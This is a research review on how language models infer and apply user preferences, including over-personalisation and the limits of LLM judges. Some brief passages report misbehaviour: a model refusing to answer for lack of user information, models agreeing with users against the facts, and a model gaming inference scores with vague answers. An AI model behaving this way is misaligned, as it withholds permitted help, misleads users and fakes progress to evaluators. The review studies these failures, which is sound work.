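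Without a reminder, most errors were of the unaware type. Reminders and other prompting methods made these rarer, but inconsistency violations then appeared. These are the clearest cases of a model knowing a preference but not acting on it, because the response itself shows that the model had identified the preference. Prompting also led to more invented preferences, and Claude 3 Sonnet often refused to answer on the grounds that it lacked information about the user.

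Training can have a similar effect to a reminder. Zhao and colleagues collected responses that Mistral 7B had written with the reminder, then trained the same model to produce them without it. On topics outside the training data, the trained model followed preferences better than the original did with any prompting method or with retrieval. Mistral had written the training examples itself, so it must already have been able to write suitable responses, and the training mainly taught it to do so without the reminder.

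### Partial use and newer models

Models also neglect preferences they have just asked about. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025), four small models questioned a simulated user before giving advice. Two of the most frequent mistakes were dropping a preference later in the conversation and applying it only partially in the answer. Partial use is easy to miss in a pass-or-fail test. A list of five restaurants for someone who avoids spicy food might contain three good choices and two bad ones, and whether it passes depends on how strict the judge is.

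In RealPref, Guo and colleagues score responses from 1 to 5 for awareness of the preference and, separately, for how well the advice fits it. The awareness score depends on whether the response mentions the preference, so it can't show whether a model that didn't mention it knew about it. In a separate check, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 96% to 97% of multiple-choice questions correctly when it saw only the conversation that revealed an unstated preference, compared with 56% without any conversation. The clues were clear enough for the model to understand, yet Guo and colleagues found that it was among the models that lacked initiative when writing advice from a full history.

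Some preferences follow from others without the user ever expressing them. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics and prefers home-cooked food might also want natural cleaning products. These preferences should be harder to satisfy, because the model has to infer them from the original ones. Yet five of the seven models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro from April 2026, scored higher on them with a reminder to use preferences than on the original preferences without one. For these five models, the lack of a reminder was a bigger obstacle than the extra step of inference.

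GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini showed the opposite pattern. The reminder helped them too, but even with it they did worse on the harder preferences than they had on the original ones without it. Their scores also fell more than the other models' did when users expressed preferences less directly or when the history grew longer. Guo and colleagues suggest that the weaker models seldom look for preferences when writing freely, so how clearly the user expressed one makes little difference. If so, better inference will help a model little until it uses the preferences it can already infer.

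## When an inferred preference should be left out

An assistant can also apply a preference where the context calls for leaving it out, which is known as over-personalisation. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes jokes, emojis and playful language in everyday chat, and who then needs a letter asking a court clerk for a filing extension. The model has remembered the preference correctly, but a playful letter could hurt the user's case.

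The more an assistant knows about someone, the more chances it has to apply a preference where it doesn't belong, because only a few of the stored preferences matter for any one request. Some of the harm is hard to notice. Suppose a keen runner who has just moved to a new city asks how to meet people. An assistant that suggests only running clubs follows the preference but leaves out the evening classes and volunteer groups it would have suggested to a stranger. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, call this preference narrowing. Across 13 models, adding user profiles and stored memories worsened narrowing scores by 41.7% on average.

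*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked 87 people to compare pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT questions. The same model wrote both responses, one with access to memories about the person and one without. With ordinary instructions, people preferred the response written with memories 38.7% of the time and the one written without them 41.9% of the time. When the prompt pushed the model to personalise wherever it could, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. Access to memories therefore gave the model no clear advantage in these comparisons. The results don't describe typical use, because the researchers chose pairs in which memory had changed the response substantially.

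### Tests of restraint

Unlike CUPID, several benchmarks from 2026 include preferences that the response should leave out.

BenchPreS covers formal messages to recipients such as tax officials, landlords and doctors. It combines 39 recipients and tasks with ten invented users, each with five preferences about things like tone, formatting and nicknames. On average, 1.7 of the five suit a given message. Yoon and colleagues measure how often a model applies the suitable preferences and how often it applies the unsuitable ones. Gemini 3 Pro applied 89% of the suitable preferences and 86% of the unsuitable ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. GPT-5.2 was the most selective of the ten models, applying 87% and 41% respectively. All ten models could list every preference when asked, so forgetting doesn't explain these results.

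Yoon and colleagues conclude that models which apply more of the suitable preferences also apply more of the unsuitable ones. This conclusion depends heavily on Mistral 7B, which applied few preferences of either kind. The two rates correlate at 0.49 across all ten models, but at only 0.07 without Mistral 7B (both correlations calculated from the published table). Among the four largest models, the rate for suitable preferences is almost constant, while the rate for unsuitable ones ranges from 41% to 86%. A benchmark that measured only the first rate would not show nearly all of the difference between these four models.

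RPEval, the benchmark from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, covers everyday requests. In one, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to help with sleep. The task is to decide whether the preference should be ignored, play some part in the response or dominate it. In cases where the preference should be ignored, people chose that answer 86% of the time, and the four models did so 6% to 38% of the time.

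The paper also reports that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, which is true of the responses they wrote. Qwen2.5-7B, the only small model tested, correctly ignored the preference in 46% of cases, compared with 2% for DeepSeek-V3, 6% for GPT-4.1 and 7% for GPT-5. But when the models only had to classify a single preference, Qwen2.5-7B was the worst of the four at recognising that it should be ignored. Better judgement therefore probably doesn't explain why it ignored more preferences when writing. It also did worse when a preference should have dominated the response (60%, against 96% to 100% for the others), so it may make less use of whatever is in the prompt. Mistral 7B shows the same pattern in BenchPreS.

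*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for three faults: bringing up irrelevant personal details, agreeing with the user against the facts, and giving much the same answer to different questions. It has 1,700 test items for 20 users. Adding a memory system lowered scores by 26% to 61% relative to the same model without one. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, such as a cooking enthusiast asking about web protocols, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory and 48.2 with Mem0. The same combination did well in the previous section, where Mem0 more than tripled GPT-4o-mini's use rate. A memory system that helps a model act on preferences can apparently also make it more likely to use them when they are irrelevant.

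Using helpful memories and leaving out unhelpful ones seem to be fairly separate abilities. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on both and found that the scores were only weakly related. The median model failed 53% of the tests for irrelevant memories. The researchers had searched for cases likely to cause failures, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often models fail in ordinary use.

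### Deciding correctly and then writing the opposite

A model that puts an unwanted joke in a letter could have gone wrong at any of three stages. In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) separate these stages: knowing whether a preference applies, deciding whether to use it, and writing a response that follows the decision. They tested four open-weight models, whose internal values anyone can download and inspect, on BenchPreS and two versions of RPEval. One version of RPEval states the user's preferences outright, and the other gives the model only conversations that reveal them.

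The simplest comparison is between two separate tasks, labelling each preference "Apply" or "Suppress" and writing the response. GPT-5.4 scores each response for leakage, using checklists like CUPID's, from 1 (no sign of the preferences it should have left out) to 10 (reflects them strongly throughout). The middle column of the table comes from a later test, in which the model labelled the preferences before writing the response.

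| BenchPreS | Unsuitable preferences labelled correctly, labelling only | Labelled correctly, labelling then writing | Leakage score, writing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 84% | 19% | 9.33 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 79% | 66% | 9.04 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91% | 77% | 9.51 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99% | 90% | 9.44 |

Gemma labelled 99% of the unsuitable preferences correctly, yet its responses were full of those same preferences.

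Jang and colleagues used linear probes to test whether the models still encoded the relevant information when prompted to write. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a label from a weighted sum of a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. They trained the probes on activations from the labelling prompts and tested them on activations from the writing prompts.

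The measure of success was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen suitable preference scores higher than a randomly chosen unsuitable one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. In the middle and later layers of Ministral-3-14B, the probes reached 0.8 to 1.0 on the writing prompts, and the other models gave similar results. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 0.5, so the result doesn't come from memorised wording.

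The information was therefore available when the model read the writing request. However, the activations come from before the first word of the response, and a probe can find information that the model never uses. In Ministral-3-14B, the probe's confidence about a preference poorly predicted whether the model handled that preference correctly.

When the model labels the preferences before writing the response, researchers can distinguish decision errors, where the response follows a wrong label, from writing errors, where the response contradicts correct labels. Decision errors outnumbered writing errors in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

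The labels were also worse than when the model only had to label. Ministral-3-8B labelled all the suitable preferences correctly, up from 87%, but only 19% of the unsuitable ones, down from 84%, because it marked nearly everything "Apply". More reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. Raising the reasoning effort of another model, GPT-OSS-20B, from low to high barely changed its leakage score on BenchPreS, which went from 8.04 to 8.06.

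Gemma's results are harder to explain. It labelled fewer of the unsuitable preferences correctly, but its accuracy on the suitable ones also fell, from 88% to 64%, whereas a growing tendency to choose "Apply" would have raised it. The labelling instructions differed slightly between the two prompts, so the comparison may mix several effects. Jang and colleagues therefore ran a more tightly controlled test.

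### Sensitivity and bias

In signal detection theory, someone might give more wrong answers because they are worse at telling two kinds of case apart (lower sensitivity) or because they tend to favour one answer (bias). A smoke alarm that goes off whenever somebody makes toast may detect smoke very well but have its threshold set too low.

With people, researchers have to infer sensitivity and bias from behaviour. With an open-weight model, they can read a score directly from the probabilities it gives to the two labels:

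score = log P(Apply) − log P(Suppress)

A positive score means that "Apply" is the more likely label. Here are invented scores for six preferences, three suitable and three unsuitable:

| | Labelling only | All scores raised by 3 | Lower sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable preferences | 4, 3, 1 | 7, 6, 4 | 4, 1, −2 |
| Unsuitable preferences | −1, −2, −4 | 2, 1, −1 | 2, −1, −3 |
| Correct labels | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
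| AUC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The last two columns each have two errors, but for different reasons. When all the scores rise by 3, every suitable preference still scores higher than every unsuitable one, so the AUC stays at 1. Subtracting 3 from each score, or moving the threshold from 0 to 3, corrects both errors. In the last column, the scores of the two groups overlap, so no threshold classifies all six preferences correctly.

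Jang and colleagues compared three prompts with identical labelling instructions. One contained nothing else, another also told the model to output "Task completed." after the labels, and the third told it to write a personalised response after them. The researchers read the scores before the model wrote anything further, so only the instruction could have affected them. They also filled in the correct labels for earlier preferences so that one mistake couldn't lead to another.

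| BenchPreS | Change in score when asked to write a response | Change when asked to output a fixed sentence | Change in AUC when asked to write a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | +3.03 | +0.11 | −0.048 |
| Ministral-3-14B | +2.44 | +0.19 | +0.022 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.26 | +0.10 | −0.018 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +5.17 | −0.47 | −0.037 |

The scores are logarithms, so an increase of 3.03 multiplies the odds of "Apply" by about 21. The request to write raised the scores in all 12 combinations, though by less on RPEval (0.30 to 1.45). A second task alone doesn't explain the increases, because the fixed sentence barely changed the scores on BenchPreS and often lowered them on RPEval.

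The change in AUC was within the researchers' margin for noise in 11 of the 12 combinations and just outside it in the other. The AUC fell in nine combinations, and some of the margins are wide, so sensitivity may have dropped a little. But such small drops can't explain why Ministral-3-8B began to mark almost everything "Apply".

The size of the shift depends partly on how the writing instruction is worded. For Ministral-3-14B, a shorter instruction that avoided the words "apply" and "suppress" reduced the shift by a little under half. When a simple sum replaced the writing task, the average shift was still 0.47, compared with 1.51 for writing.

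### Correcting the threshold

If the request to write raises all the scores by roughly the same amount, subtracting that amount should correct many of the labels. Jang and colleagues used a fifth of the cases to estimate a single amount for each model and dataset, then subtracted it from the scores before the model chose each label. On BenchPreS, the share of unsuitable preferences labelled correctly rose from 15% to 71% for Ministral-3-8B and from 86% to 95% for Gemma.

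Better labels didn't always lead to much better responses. On the version of RPEval with stated preferences, the correction raised Ministral-3-8B's share of correct labels from 55% to 70%, but its leakage score fell only from 5.37 to 4.94. Gemma had hardly any shift to correct on this dataset, and both its labels and its leakage score of 4.68 stayed the same.

The other fix is to have the model label the preferences in a separate call that doesn't mention writing, then add those labels to the writing prompt. The next table gives average leakage scores for the four models, calculated from the published figures.

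| Average leakage score (1 to 10) | Writing only | Labelling then writing, one call | Labelling in a separate call |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchPreS | 9.3 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| RPEval, preferences stated | 8.4 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| RPEval, preferences in conversations | 6.8 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

On BenchPreS, the separate call nearly solves the problem and raises the average score for following suitable preferences from 7.6 to 8.4 out of 10. On RPEval, it barely improves on labelling and writing in one call. When the preferences were in conversations, both Ministral models did worse with the separate call than with the single one.

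The likely reason is that the labels were less accurate to begin with. Even when the models only had to label, they recognised 66% to 75% of the unsuitable preferences in RPEval's conversations. Labelling in a separate call prevents the request to write from distorting the model's judgement, but it doesn't correct labels the model would get wrong anyway.

The results also suggest that a shifted threshold only partly explains over-personalisation. Gemma had the largest shift on BenchPreS, yet labelling the preferences before writing, in the same call, cut its leakage score from 9.44 to 1.83. Labelling them in a separate call reduced it only slightly further, to 1.06. Most of Gemma's leakage therefore came from writing without first stating a decision, and it may not have evaluated each preference separately. Ministral-3-8B fits the threshold explanation better, since its leakage score was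 still 8.62 when it labelled and wrote in one call but fell to 2.71 with a separate call.

### The same inference, a different response

A model can thus tell suitable preferences from unsuitable ones almost perfectly when asked, yet still use unsuitable ones in a response, because being asked to write lowers its threshold for applying them. No test of what the model knows about the user would detect this. In the formula from the first section, the inference rate k stays the same when the threshold drops, while the use rate u and the satisfaction rate s probably rise because the model applies more preferences of both kinds. Since the formula counts only preferences that the response should satisfy, a model could improve its satisfaction score by becoming less selective, even though more unsuitable preferences would appear in its responses.

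It is less clear how widely this applies. The four models in the threshold experiment have at most 31 billion parameters, and the researchers could not have read the same scores from a closed model. BenchPreS offers some indirect evidence about larger models. Yoon and colleagues added two sentences to the prompt, telling the model to include only preferences that suit the task and to suppress any that would violate its norms, without saying which preferences those were.

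| BenchPreS | Unsuitable preferences applied | With the added instruction | Suitable preferences applied | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 13% | 89% | 85% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53% | 14% | 88% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61% | 41% | 88% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 22% | 87% | 87% |

A general instruction was enough to make Gemini 3 Pro leave out most of the unsuitable preferences, so it must already have been able to tell those preferences from suitable ones. These figures cannot show whether the instruction moved a threshold or made the model consider each preference separately.

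These results also depend on the prompt. The original BenchPreS prompt says that memories about the user "should be considered" in constructing the response. The writing prompt that Jang and colleagues used tells the model to draw on the stored preferences, although it also mentions relevance. Both prompts encourage the model to personalise, so an assistant with a more cautious system prompt might use preferences where they don't belong much less often, even with the same knowledge of its user.

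The prompt may also explain why the models in RPEval's original experiment did so badly at recognising irrelevant preferences, while those tested by Jang and colleagues recognised 74% to 81% of them when the preferences were stated. The original prompt first tells the model that it is a personalised assistant, and it includes the option of partly using the preference. Jang and colleagues gave only two options and explained when to suppress a preference. They also used newer models, so the prompt probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

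One weakness of the leakage scores is that GPT-5.4 both wrote the checklists and marked all the responses. Checking whether a letter contains emojis is fairly easy, and in BenchPreS a different judge, DeepSeek-R1, agreed with a human annotator on 89% of such questions. Judging whether personalisation has improved a response is harder. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the response that used their memories in 45% of the pairs where they had a clear preference. GPT-5.2, given those memories, chose it in 67% of the same pairs.

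## When a response scores well without any inference

A response can satisfy a preference that the model never inferred, and the last term of the formula, (1 − k)·g, covers these cases. Sometimes this happens by luck, as when someone who likes short answers asks a question that only has a short answer. Sometimes nearly everyone shares the preference, so any good response satisfies it. The model may also guess from a stereotype, for example by explaining every technical term to a user who mentions grandchildren. The user may be happy in all these cases, but a high satisfaction score is poor evidence that the model learned anything about that user.

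LLM judges may also rate a response as personalised when it isn't, which inflates the measured value of g.

### Acting as if it knew the user

Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, tested how easily this happens. Without giving Qwen3.5-27B any information about a user, they had it answer 100 ordinary prompts under three conditions: no system prompt, an instruction to be warm, and an instruction to write as if it knew the user well. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, answered the same prompts. The judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, then rated each response for quality and personalisation. When rating personalisation, it received either no information about the user, a random list of attributes or a random invented persona.

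| Average rating | Quality | Personalisation, no information | Personalisation, attributes | Personalisation, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, told to be warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, told to act as if it knew the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 |

When the judge had a persona to check against, pretending to know the user raised the rating from 0.81 to 1.78. The rating more than doubled but stayed near the bottom of the scale, so the pretence had little effect. (The scale supposedly runs from 1 to 10, so the judge must have given some zeros.) When the judge had no information about the user, the pretence worked almost completely, raising the rating from 1.90 to 8.89.

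The gap between the large and small models matters more for benchmarks like CUPID, where the judge is given the true preference. When the judge had a list of attributes, the large model scored 4.87 and the small one 3.41, though neither had any information about the user. Some of this difference may be real, since a model that writes better probably pleases more people by chance. CUPID's checklist should reduce the effect of general quality, but any remaining effect would raise the correlation between inferring preferences and satisfying them, because models that write better also tend to infer better.

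### Making preferences impossible to guess

Spohn and colleagues designed their benchmark, APM (Arbitrary Preference Mapping), so that neither stereotypes nor general quality help on average.

Each simulated user has ten attributes that describe how the user writes prompts, including enthusiastic, verbose and anxious. An attribute is +1 if the user shows the trait, −1 if the user shows its opposite, and 0 otherwise. In the main tests, each user has only one nonzero attribute. A language model rewrites ordinary prompts in the user's style, and two of the rewritten prompts form the user's history.

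Each of the ten response principles is a way to write a response, such as persuasively, casually or elaborately. A hidden matrix, C, links the attributes to the principles. The entry C(j, i) is positive if users with attribute i want principle j, negative if they want to avoid it, and 0 if they don't care. In the main tests, each attribute affects exactly one randomly chosen principle, in a random direction, so enthusiastic users might want persuasive responses in one run of the benchmark and dislike them in the next.

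The judge scores the response on each principle separately, from 1 to 10, and never has to decide whether it seems personalised. If a(i) is the user's value for attribute i and J(j) is the judge's score for principle j, then

reward = the sum of C(j, i) × a(i) × J(j) over all attributes and principles

Within a run, C is the same for every user. A personalisation method can therefore collect feedback from 4,000 training users, learn that enthusiastic users like persuasion, then look for enthusiasm in the prompts of 1,000 new ones.

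Spohn and colleagues prove that a response written without the user's history has an expected reward of zero, whatever the judge's bias. The proof requires that every entry of C average zero over the random draws and that C be independent of the user's attributes, the request and the response.

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so we can look at one term, C(j, i) × a(i) × J(j). Because C is independent of everything else, the expected value of this term is the expected value of C(j, i), which is zero, times the expected value of a(i) × J(j). The sum therefore has an expected value of zero. A biased judge changes only J(j), so the expected value is still zero.

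This invented example has two principles, persuasive and casual, and an enthusiastic user whose four possible preferences are equally likely. The judge gives a generic response 8 for persuasiveness and 3 for casualness. In the next column, the judge overrates persuasiveness by 2 points. The last column is for a model that knows the preference and writes a response that scores 9 on each principle the user wants and 2 on each one the user dislikes.

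| What the user wants | Generic response | Generic response, biased judge | Response that follows the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| More persuasive | +8 | +10 | +9 |
| Less persuasive | −8 | −10 | −2 |
| More casual | +3 | +3 | +9 |
| Less casual | −3 | −3 | −2 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | +3.5 |

A generic response satisfies some users by luck but disappoints others just as much. By a similar argument, one generic response beats another exactly half the time, if a tie counts as half a win.

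The theorem holds on average over many draws of C, so a generic model can still do well or badly in a single run. Spohn and colleagues average their results over ten draws. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the judge is accurate. If the judge gave every response the same scores, even a model with perfect inference would average zero. Finally, the theorem doesn't cover a method that trains on users' feedback, even if the method ignores the history, because it learns something about C from that training. Such a method could still infer the user's style from the new request alone.

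### Routing, retrieval and the oracle

Spohn and colleagues tested three kinds of personalisation:

- Routing trains a small classifier to predict the user's strongest preference from the history, then puts an instruction such as "be persuasive" in the system prompt.
- Retrieval finds the three most similar training users and shows the model either responses they liked and disliked or summaries of their preferences.
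- Prompt optimisation turns the history into a learned vector that goes in front of the request, and trains the writing model to use it.

The oracle works like routing but receives the user's true strongest preference. In the table, the gain is the method's average score minus the average score of a generic response by the same model. Wins per loss is the number of users for whom the method scored higher than the generic response, divided by the number for whom it scored lower.

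| | Llama 3.1 8B, gain | Llama 3.1 8B, wins per loss | Qwen3.5-27B, gain | Qwen3.5-27B, wins per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another generic response | +0.01 | 1.01 | +0.02 | 1.04 |
| Retrieval, example responses | +0.01 | 0.99 | +0.22 | 1.17 |
| Retrieval, summaries | −0.02 | 0.98 | +0.26 | 1.16 |
| Prompt optimisation | −0.01 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Routing | +0.65 | 1.40 | +1.11 | 1.79 |
| Oracle | +1.00 | 1.64 | +1.93 | 2.88 |

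Retrieval helped only the stronger model. One reason is that text similarity mostly reflects topic, so retrieved users may ask about the same things as the new user without sharing any preferences. Prompt optimisation, which starts from the same kind of text representation, didn't help at all.

With Qwen, routing achieved 58% of the oracle's gain (calculated from the table). The only difference between them is that routing bases the instruction on a predicted preference and the oracle uses the true one, so the remaining 42% is lost to imperfect inference. Part of that loss comes from how the classifier was trained. When Spohn and colleagues trained it to predict users' scores for all the principles instead of a single label, the gain rose from 1.11 to 1.33.

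Longer histories give cleaner evidence that better inference causes better responses. Routing gained 0.76 with one past prompt and 1.50 with four. The writing model isn't given the history, so the extra prompts can only have helped by improving the classifier's prediction. Routing also matched the oracle when there were only two attributes and two principles to choose from, with gains of 2.47 and 2.43.

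Even with the oracle, which supplied the user's true preference, Qwen lost about a quarter of the comparisons that weren't ties. Some requests, such as short factual questions, leave little room for style, and the generic response sometimes matches the user's preference by chance. The writing model also matters, since Llama gained less from the true preference (1.00) than Qwen did from the classifier's imperfect prediction (1.11).

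The style instructions also made Qwen less accurate. Routing lowered its accuracy by 10.5 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and by 14.1 points on a test of age bias.

### When a stereotype is right

Arbitrary links make the test fair but unlike real life. Someone who writes long, careful messages may well prefer long, careful replies, and a good assistant should use that clue until it learns otherwise. Doing so doesn't raise a model's score on APM. A model that scores badly could still serve real users fairly well, because its guesses about them would be right more often than chance.

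Stereotypes about social groups can carry some information too. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) cites earlier work in which tailoring responses to attributes such as gender or race made them more helpful. Such tailoring is risky, because in the paper's own experiments models responded differently depending on whether a name, a conversation history or an explicit statement conveyed the user's identity. A user's preferences wouldn't change with the type of cue, yet explicit statements produced the strongest bias.

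A stereotype is most harmful when a model keeps it despite better evidence. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) found that models infer users' demographics from stereotypical cues in conversation and, for several groups, keep the inference even after the user states a different identity. Such a model might satisfy the average member of a group but fail those who differ from the average, who have the most to gain from personalisation.

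### Real users and their own requests

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these tests with real users. They invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot responses two years earlier. Each person wrote their own prompts and talked to four models without knowing which was which. The first was a generic Llama model. The second was trained on everyone's pooled earlier ratings, and the third also learned a separate representation of each user from that person's ratings. The fourth received a description of the user in its prompt.

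On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the individually tuned model 5.8 points above the generic one and the pooled model 4.3 points above it. About three quarters of the improvement therefore didn't require adapting to the individual. The model with a description in its prompt scored 3.6 points below the generic one, although Kirk and colleagues attribute much of this gap to its shorter responses. Its average rating was 52 when the description contained only demographics and 59 when it also summarised the user's preferences.

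Participants also chose which response felt most personalised, and in 79.4% of trials it was the one they liked best. Responses from the pooled and generic models both felt more personalised than those from the model given a description of the user. People, like LLM judges, may mistake a good response for a personal one. They also gave higher ratings to longer and more sycophantic responses, so a user's own rating isn't a pure measure of satisfied preferences either.

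Two smaller studies show the same confusion between quality and fit. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), participants preferred personalised responses in 62% of comparisons, although these were written for invented people whose preferences the participants didn't know. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), participants rated a personalised assistant more helpful than an ordinary one (3.08 against 2.84) but slightly less well matched to their expertise (2.92 against 3.00).

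### Do judges agree with users?

Judges and users agree fairly well about which system is better, but much less about individual responses. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using the participant's demographics and descriptions of their values and preferences. When it ranked the conversations the participant had ranked, its overall scores for the four models correlated with the human scores at 0.99. But it picked the participant's favourite model in only 40% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. GPT-4o also ranked the pooled model above the individually tuned one, so it missed the small benefit of individual tuning that the experiment was designed to detect.

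Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, found a similar problem with a research tool that infers a user's interests from papers and writes reports to match. In interviews, 21 researchers tried it on their own questions and were satisfied with 73% of its output. Four LLM judges then tried to predict which outputs the researchers had liked, and none did better than always guessing the more common answer. The test was hard because many of the liked outputs closely resembled disliked ones in style.

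The tool also suggests ways to tailor each report. With simulated users, a judge preferred the personalised suggestions to generic ones in 91% to 95% of comparisons. In a pilot study, five real users liked both kinds of suggestion about equally often, although all five preferred the personalised reports to generic ones.

Some studies report much higher agreement, but with people other than the intended user. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), the judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 90% of comparisons. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), judges agreed with annotators 76% of the time when neither chose a tie, and the annotators agreed with each other 65% of the time. An outsider has to guess what the user would like, as the judge does, so the two can agree and both be wrong.

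*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) also used outside annotators, but with attributes inferred from real people's conversations. The study gave five models only the attributes that annotators considered relevant to the request. The annotators still rated 54.6% of the personalised responses no better than generic ones. On a scale where 3 means no difference, their average rating was 3.18, while the LLM judges' averages ranged from 3.41 to 4.02.

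The annotators' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.33, and the judges' ratings correlated with theirs at between 0.11 and 0.38. Llama 3.3 70B, the judge with the highest correlation, also overrated personalisation the most. Several judges gave higher scores to responses that openly mentioned a user's attributes, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", but these mentions barely affected the annotators' ratings.

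### Simulated users are easier to read

Simulated users can make inference look more useful than it is. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) had GPT-4o summarise Wikipedia articles for participants to edit for an assigned audience, such as children or busy managers. One method showed GPT-4o the participant's last five edits, and another kept a written list of preferences inferred from the edits. A method succeeded if the next summary needed fewer changes.

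When GPT-4o also played the participants, both methods beat an unpersonalised baseline after a single example. With 30 real people, showing past edits brought no significant improvement between the first and last summaries. The written list did bring a significant improvement, but Gröner and Chiou distrust this result because everyone in that group had mostly deleted sentences. They conclude that neither method helped real people, but with only 8 to 13 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

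GPT-4o's edits were more extreme and more consistent than people's, which made its preferences easier to infer. In one case, the system also correctly inferred a real participant's preference without satisfying it. It noted that the user had shortened a summary significantly, but not the length, and later summaries were no shorter.

Simulated users are also easier to deal with in conversation than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. The simulators were too cooperative, gave overly positive feedback and were rarely frustrated or ambiguous. As a result, AI agents succeeded more often with them than with real users.

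The difference between real and synthetic conversations also affects the inference step. Zhang and colleagues had a model infer attributes from both kinds, and annotators found problems with an additional 22% of the attributes when the conversations were real. The synthetic conversations included some from CUPID and PrefEval. The most common mistake was to generalise too far, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French.

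## How personalised alignment should be evaluated

Kim and colleagues recommend running CUPID on the inference task alone, with their small model PrefMatcher-7B as the grader. This costs less because the tested model writes one sentence instead of a full response, and GPT-4o isn't needed to grade hundreds of long responses. The saving is limited because the tested model still has to read about 8,200 tokens of conversation first.

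PrefMatcher-7B is Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on 4,224 examples that GPT-4o had scored. The examples were based on 64 extra invented users and the preferences that three models of differing strength inferred for them. PrefMatcher-7B's agreement with the majority human rating is 0.748 on Krippendorff's alpha, close to GPT-4o's 0.769. The two graders rank CUPID's ten models in the same order, and the F1 scores they give each model differ by at most 1.4 points.

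PrefMatcher-7B is therefore a good replacement for GPT-4o as a grader of inference. But neither grader sees a response, so their correlation of 0.997 says nothing about satisfaction. The correlation between inference and generation scores is 0.77 with either grader. (This figure and the other calculations for CUPID below use the published averages.)

### What the proxy costs

The inference test puts 9 of CUPID's 45 pairs of models in the wrong order. How often it goes wrong depends on how close the two inference scores are:

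| Difference in inference F1 | Pairs of models | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 points | 13 | 5 |
| 5 to 10 points | 15 | 4 |
| More than 10 points | 17 | 0 |

When two models' inference scores differ by less than 10 points, the model with the higher score is the worse writer about a third of the time. In the nine misordered pairs, choosing by inference score gives a model whose generation score is 0.46 points lower on average, and 0.98 points lower at worst (Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of o3-mini). Someone using inference scores to choose the best of all ten models would pick Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 0.52 points lower on generation than DeepSeek-R1.

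The inference test is good enough for coarse screening. A developer with ten candidate models could use it to drop the two weakest, which come last on both tasks, and run the generation test on the rest. A harsher cut is riskier, since keeping only the top five on inference would have eliminated o3-mini, which ranks third in generation.

The inference test also helps diagnose failures, because a stated preference is short and easy to check. Kim and colleagues could see that DeepSeek-R1 was drawing on the wrong conversations only because the model had stated the user preference it inferred. They could not have identified this error from a generation score of 4 out of 10.

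The test is much less useful for deciding whether a product is good enough to release. Suppose a company requires an average generation score of 7, and a new model's inference score is in the middle of CUPID's range. A straight-line fit to the ten models predicts a generation score of 6.3, with a 95% prediction interval from about 4.8 to 7.8. That interval is about as wide as the full range of the ten models' generation scores, 4.76 to 7.68, so knowing the inference score hardly narrows the estimate.

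Inference scores are also not a safe way to judge a change to a system. When Kim and colleagues replaced the conversations with summaries, the inference scores of four models fell, but three of them wrote better responses.

### When the proxy becomes the target

A proxy can become less accurate once developers train a model to score well on it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) explains this by splitting a reward into a true part and a spurious part, a feature that happens to be rewarded in the preference data. The harder a developer optimises the reward, the more the spurious part can determine which outputs score highest.

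In CUPID, vague wording might spuriously raise inference scores. An answer vague enough to earn half a mark on every item would have an F1 score of 50, higher than the average of nine of the ten models. If the grader accepted such answers, a model trained on inference scores might learn to write them without improving its responses to users.

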